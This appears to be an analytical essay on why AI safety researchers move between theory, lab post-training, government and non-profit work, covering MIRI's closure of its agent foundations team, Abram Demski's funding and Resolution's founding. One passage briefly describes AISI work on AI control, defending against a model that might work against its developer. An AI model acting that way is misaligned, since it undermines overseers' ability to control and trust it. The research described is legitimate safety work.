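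MIRI therefore lost hope in its engineering projects before it closed its theory team, and it didn't turn to post-training as an alternative. Its leaders thought that most alignment researchers were working on side issues or assuming away the hardest part of the problem. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then made some of its staff more pessimistic about how much time was left, but politicians and the public took the risk of human extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. In 2023 it began to prioritize policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it still supported technical research, but no longer as its top priority.

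Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a note to the strategy update, arguing that research would be MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theory that regulators could apply.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different research focus, or making it a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella and funding it with donations reserved for that purpose, but decided against both.

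MIRI could have afforded to keep the team. That December, MIRI (2024) expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. It hadn't held a formal fundraiser since 2019. It expected its spending to rise from $5.6 million in 2024 to between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, as it hired for communications and technical governance. It explained that alignment research had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

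The closure supports one explanation for the employer's move away from theory and another for the staff's. MIRI's leaders thought theory was too slow, and their decision to close the team left its researchers without theory jobs. No rival employer's salary was involved. A researcher from the team who later joined a lab might seem to have been drawn away by money, but would already have lost the theory job.

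One reader of the announcement asked why an organisation that wanted to halt AI development would stop funding research that a halt would allow time for. An employee replied that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the employee was glad that others would continue. The reader's objection has some force, because whether theory is too slow depends on how quickly others build powerful AI, and a successful halt would make slow research more valuable.

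### Abram Demski's search for funding

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024), Demski wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month. Discussions about the team's future, then grant applications and a job search, had taken up much of his research time that year. He hadn't secured any funding. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to continue with roughly the same work, so he expected to stay in agent foundations.

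He mainly studied whether an agent that can modify itself will keep properties such as safety. He also wanted to work in public. MIRI's secrecy had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and he thought it had slowed the research by cutting off feedback. Lack of feedback is already one of the main disadvantages of theoretical work, and a secretive employer can make it worse.

Demski also set up a page where supporters could pay him monthly. He preferred this to regularly justifying his work in grant applications. Commenters pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest level, $50 a month. A salary of $150,000 would take 250 people at that level, before fees. He added a $500 level, and someone quickly signed up. The same salary would then take 25 supporters, which is still a lot for a subject with so few followers.

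By January 2026, as Demski (2026) reported in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, grants and donations had paid for his work in 2025 and would pay for 2026, and he was looking for money for 2027. He had mentored four people, two of whom became co-authors of his paper on trust between agents. A second paper made the theory a little more realistic by allowing any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's own thinking, whereas the first had treated self-modification as a special kind of action with known effects. He was also due to mentor at MATS, whose page *Abram Demski* lists him as a research scientist in agent foundations at an organisation called AFFINE.

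Demski's case shows that theorists don't always leave as soon as their job ends, but he was already well known in the field and had readers willing to pay him. A less established member of the team with the same convictions could have failed to raise a salary.

The other members' later careers are harder to follow. When MIRI announced the closure, someone helping the team look for a host organisation expected most members to find one. This person had initially opposed the split, but came to think that theorists would do better with their own institution, where they could raise money and set their own agenda. The team hadn't yet agreed on a leader or a common programme, so independence would let each member follow their own ideas, but they would have to spend more time fundraising.

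### Reasons for joining and leaving labs

Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate as a method of scalable oversight, has moved twice since 2023. He first left Google DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) explained that he thought progress on technical safety was too slow, coordination among AI developers needed more resources, and governments had an important part to play in it. In May 2026 he announced that he was leaving AISI for family reasons and would start a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area.

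The non-profit Resolution launched in June. Its founders came from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, the research organisation Jesse Hoogland had been running. They considered joining a lab, which would have given them access to models and better security. They chose independence because they wanted to be free to speak out if alignment proved too difficult, and they thought labs had put most of their safety effort into too few ideas.

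Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, including John Schulman, a co-founder, and Jeffrey Wu, who had worked on InstructGPT. Another of the eight, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, later co-wrote Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers, so he continued alignment research at another lab. A list of departures can't show how many of the others did the same.

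The next table gives the reasons that researchers have stated publicly.

| Who and when | Move | Reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | OpenAI to Anthropic | Disagreement over priorities; too little compute |
| Demski, August 2024 | MIRI to independent research | MIRI closed his team; others advised him to continue with theory |
| Irving, May 2026, about 2023 | Google DeepMind to AISI | Slow progress on safety; weak coordination; the role of governments |
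| Irving, May 2026 | AISI to a new non-profit | Family reasons |
| Resolution's founders, June 2026 | AISI and Timaeus to Resolution | Freedom to speak; a wider range of ideas; a larger group of theorists |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Left Anthropic | Fear that AI could kill all humans |

None of them says they moved for higher pay. Three of the six moves were out of a lab, and only Leike's was into one. Nobody in the table moved from a slower agenda or a lab safety team to a product-facing post-training team, the move that matters most to the claim about career incentives. Six cases can't show that this move is rare. Someone who changes teams inside a company has no new employer to announce and may not be allowed to describe the new work.

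#### Why these accounts can mislead

People seldom give money as their reason for a career move, especially when colleagues think the work could decide whether humanity survives. A researcher who doubles their salary and also wants to work with better models can mention only the models without lying. Demski wrote openly about money because he was short of it. Needing money is easier to admit than wanting more of it, so personal accounts will tend to make funding shortages look more important than high pay.

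People who leave labs also write about their choice more often than people who stay. Suppose 100 safety researchers join labs and 20 later leave. If 40% of those who leave and 5% of those who stay explain their choice in public, there would be eight accounts from leavers and four from stayers. A reader might conclude that most people regret joining a lab, because two-thirds of the accounts would come from the one-fifth who left.

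Former employees may also have legal reasons to keep quiet. MIRI's newsletter announcing its team's closure also noted a report by Kelsey Piper of Vox about OpenAI's exit agreements. These had indefinitely banned departing staff from criticising the company or even mentioning the ban. Those who broke it could lose vested shares, so an honest account of why they left could have cost them a lot of money. OpenAI's executives later told former employees that they wouldn't enforce the agreements.

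Many of these accounts also had a practical purpose. Demski was asking for donations, Irving was encouraging people to apply to AISI, and Resolution was hiring. This affects which reasons they emphasise, though it doesn't make those reasons false. A founder who wants to recruit from labs will write more about intellectual freedom than about the salary cut a recruit might have to take.

### The argument over working at a lab

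People in the field disagree about whether a researcher can join a lab and still choose their own questions, and about whether safety work at a lab does more to make AI safe or to help the company build it faster. Few think every alignment researcher should work in the same kind of place.

#### Mark Xu's advice

Xu works at the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit Paul Christiano founded. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Xu (2024) suggested that more safety researchers should consider Google DeepMind. Google owns many processors, so it might end up building the most capable models, and a strong safety team there could then matter a great deal. Anthropic rented its computing power and could be in trouble if its supplier became a competitor.

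Xu thought that Anthropic's stronger safety culture made it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work, and that this could attract more of them than was best for the field. This career incentive doesn't involve pay or post-training. Researchers who all want to reduce the risks from AI could still crowd into one company because their colleagues there share their concerns.

On this view, Google DeepMind offered more influence but a harder job with more office politics. In reply, one person questioned whether it offered more influence, since Google is much larger and harder to change. Another person, who had spent at least tens of hours trying to understand and influence both companies, thought that Google DeepMind was beyond repair and that Anthropic might still become a good lab. Others defended Google DeepMind for supporting international cooperation on AI and for publicly discussing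 how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

Several replies depended on how individual contributions to safety combine. If a single weak point at a lab can cause a disaster, one more good researcher at a careless lab may achieve very little. If safety depends on many imperfect layers of protection, each extra researcher helps. Concentrating good people in one place may also make them all more productive, which would favour Anthropic even if its safety team is already large.

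Xu thought choosing between the two labs mattered less than choosing whether to work at a lab at all. He advised researchers to think hard about how a lab job might limit their later careers. He thought that after an AI disaster, the public might see former lab staff as "corrupted", much as some climate campaigners might distrust a person who had joined an oil company to reduce its emissions. He didn't see current safety staff this way himself.

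One person answered with the careers of three researchers. Christiano went from OpenAI to the Alignment Research Center, then became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Irving worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the UK's AISI. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, then founded METR. Xu replied that he was worried about future opinion, after a disaster that hasn't happened, so these careers can't test his concern.

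The examples show that a lab job doesn't have to rule out a career in non-profits or government. Christiano and Irving are also counterexamples to the idea that researchers only drift from theory towards post-training. Both contributed early to RLHF, but Christiano left to work on alignment theory, and Irving now leads an organisation with a strong interest in theory. However, both had excellent reputations and could raise money for their own organisations. Someone who has spent four years fixing faults in an unreleased model may find the same move much harder.

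#### How labs can bend research

Irving once thought that labs were the best place for most of the safety work he wanted to do. When he left DeepMind, he believed he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy. He later called this "a bad take". Some studies are easiest to run inside a company, such as those that need reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the newest model's internals. People at a lab can easily come to believe that these are also the most important. He thinks this habit, along with a shared culture and some groupthink, leaves labs with a fairly narrow set of approaches.

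Research at AISI gave Irving a counterexample. When its staff began to study AI control, no developer had defences against a model that might work against it. One AISI team designed simulated defences and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems. Irving doesn't claim that AISI's research caused this, but the example shows that outsiders can begin useful work before labs do and without access to the labs' training runs.

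Resolution's founders described how a researcher at a lab can stop working on a question even though nobody forbids it. A lab might hire someone and promise them time for unusual ideas. Then a new model has an urgent fault, and helping to fix it is clearly useful. Each request for help may be reasonable, but after a year of them the researcher has done little of the planned work. The founders expected the same pressure at their own organisation. They hoped to resist it by making varied research bets part of the culture from the start, and by supporting and working with other independent organisations.

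Some critics advise even safety researchers to stay away from labs. They argue that labs use most safety methods to improve their next product, as happened with RLHF, and that a respected safety team helps a company justify building more powerful models. On this view, an excellent researcher could do more harm than a mediocre one. The argument is weaker for work that can't improve a product and that the lab allows the researcher to publish, such as a test showing that a release is dangerous.

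#### Why safety researchers might need to be there

Defenders of lab work argue that alignment methods can protect people only if someone applies them to the most capable systems, which happens mostly in post-training. A theorist may prove that debate works under certain conditions, but a team at a lab has to find out whether a real training run comes close to meeting them. Defenders also argue that if everyone who cares about alignment stays outside the labs, other people will decide how to apply these methods.

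Resolution's founders partly agree. They wrote that people close to frontier models are best placed to solve some problems, and that no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers train models at the largest scale. They want to change this by combining theory with engineering. They expect a better theory of neural networks to improve post-training in the near term, so the two are complementary in their plan.

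An author's employer may matter less for research that anyone can publish. One of Xu's readers argued that a useful alignment result is still useful if it comes from Google, and that a few more safety researchers there would neither solve the race between companies nor make it worse. The argument is most convincing for alignment experiments and less so for a product team's private methods, which no outsider can use.

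The two sides disagree most about what happens when AI systems become better than people at the work they do. If the methods that work on today's models keep working, a researcher who improves them at a lab has probably made a good choice, and the small number of theorists matters less. If the methods fail then, some of the field's effort should already be going into alternatives. In an interview with Reed (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Irving said he expected a "phase shift" as models go beyond human intelligence. Neither side can test this yet, so two researchers with the same salary and the same evidence could reasonably choose different jobs.

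### Do researchers' beliefs match their jobs?

In the autumn of 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, with one person answering 52.

Such a difference could decide whether theory is worth doing. Suppose the hypothetical theorist from earlier, who has a 10% chance of a result each year, needs five more years to turn a result into a usable method. With nine years left, the theorist has four years to find a result, and the chance of success is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. With 52 years left, it is about 99%. The median researcher and the one with the longest estimate could agree about the value of agent foundations and the skill of the people doing it, and still disagree about whether to begin.

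The poll covers one organisation, and MIRI's leaders were already pessimistic, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the field. It was also about when AGI would arrive, not which agendas looked promising. MATS's interviews with employers are little help on that question either, because they were mainly about what kind of people the employers wanted to hire. A survey could include the question "If pay, compute and job security were the same everywhere, which agenda would you work on?" If many post-training staff named a slower agenda, better terms would be a likely reason they chose post-training, whereas conviction would be more likely if nearly all named post-training.

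A researcher's conviction might have come after the job. Irving held his earlier opinion about labs while he worked at one and changed it during two years in government. His present view also suits his current job leading an independent organisation. In the discussion of Xu's advice, two people who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind urged others to join them. They may be right about the team, but people who disliked it would be less likely to stay and recruit.

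Researchers' beliefs could match their jobs for three reasons. Researchers may choose employers they agree with. Employers may hire people who agree with them, as Anthropic does when it tells applicants that it treats AI research as an empirical science. And people may come to value whatever they work on, partly because they understand it better than the alternatives. Because of the third possibility, surveys taken after people have changed jobs are hard to trust, which is another reason for fellowships to start asking people about their beliefs when they apply.

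Demski stayed in the same field after losing his job. MIRI's leaders changed their minds while they still had money, then changed their organisation. In both cases, belief influenced the work more than the reverse. But people who act against their own short-term interests may not be typical.

### How well the four explanations hold up

There is good evidence of a job shortage in agent foundations. MIRI closed one of the few established teams, and employers told MATS that they had too many inexperienced people who wanted to work on ideas instead of experiments. But Resolution's founders believed that funders had trouble spending their money because too few experienced researchers were available to start new teams. Beginners may therefore be unable to find theory jobs even when funding is available. More money alone would not solve this, because beginners need supervisors, and Resolution doesn't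 plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring.

Doubts about whether enough time remains explain why MIRI's leaders gave up on theory, but not why anyone would join a post-training team. Those doubts might lead a researcher into post-training only if they also believed that current methods could be made to work. MIRI did not believe this, and its pessimism led it to policy work. Recent progress in AI could also speed up theory, even as it shortens the time available. Resolution's founders argue that AI systems can now do serious mathematics, and that proofs filter automated research better than experiments do.

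Researchers rarely mention better job terms when they explain why they moved, but they would leave them out even if the terms had mattered, so their accounts are poor evidence that terms played no part. The main reason to take this explanation seriously is still the large salary gap between labs and outside employers, particularly for people choosing between a lab and a non-profit.

The belief that post-training matters most is also hard to judge from researchers' accounts of why they moved, because people who hold it may never have worked on anything else. The best indirect evidence is that Anthropic advertised matching salary ranges for alignment and production post-training jobs in March 2026. A candidate with both offers who chose production work must have had a reason other than the advertised salary, though not necessarily conviction.

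Resolution may be a better test than any of these. It aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. If only half of them worked on theory, that would still be 20 to 40 people, compared with the 12 that McAleese counted at the Alignment Research Center and the three agent foundations groups. Built In Charlotte's job-board profile, *Resolution*, gives its initial funding as $160 million, which would be about $670,000 a year per person if it averaged 60 staff over four years. That money has to cover compute as well as salaries, and the founders expect to spend heavily on AI systems that do research.

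Resolution could distinguish between the explanations by publishing how many offers it made to lab employees and why people declined. If experienced researchers left labs for lower salaries, a lack of suitable jobs had probably kept them there. If they came only when Resolution matched their pay and replaced their unvested shares, the labs' pay and equity had kept them there. If most refused a matching offer because they thought their current work was more useful, that would be good evidence of conviction, although they would have formed that view while working at a lab.
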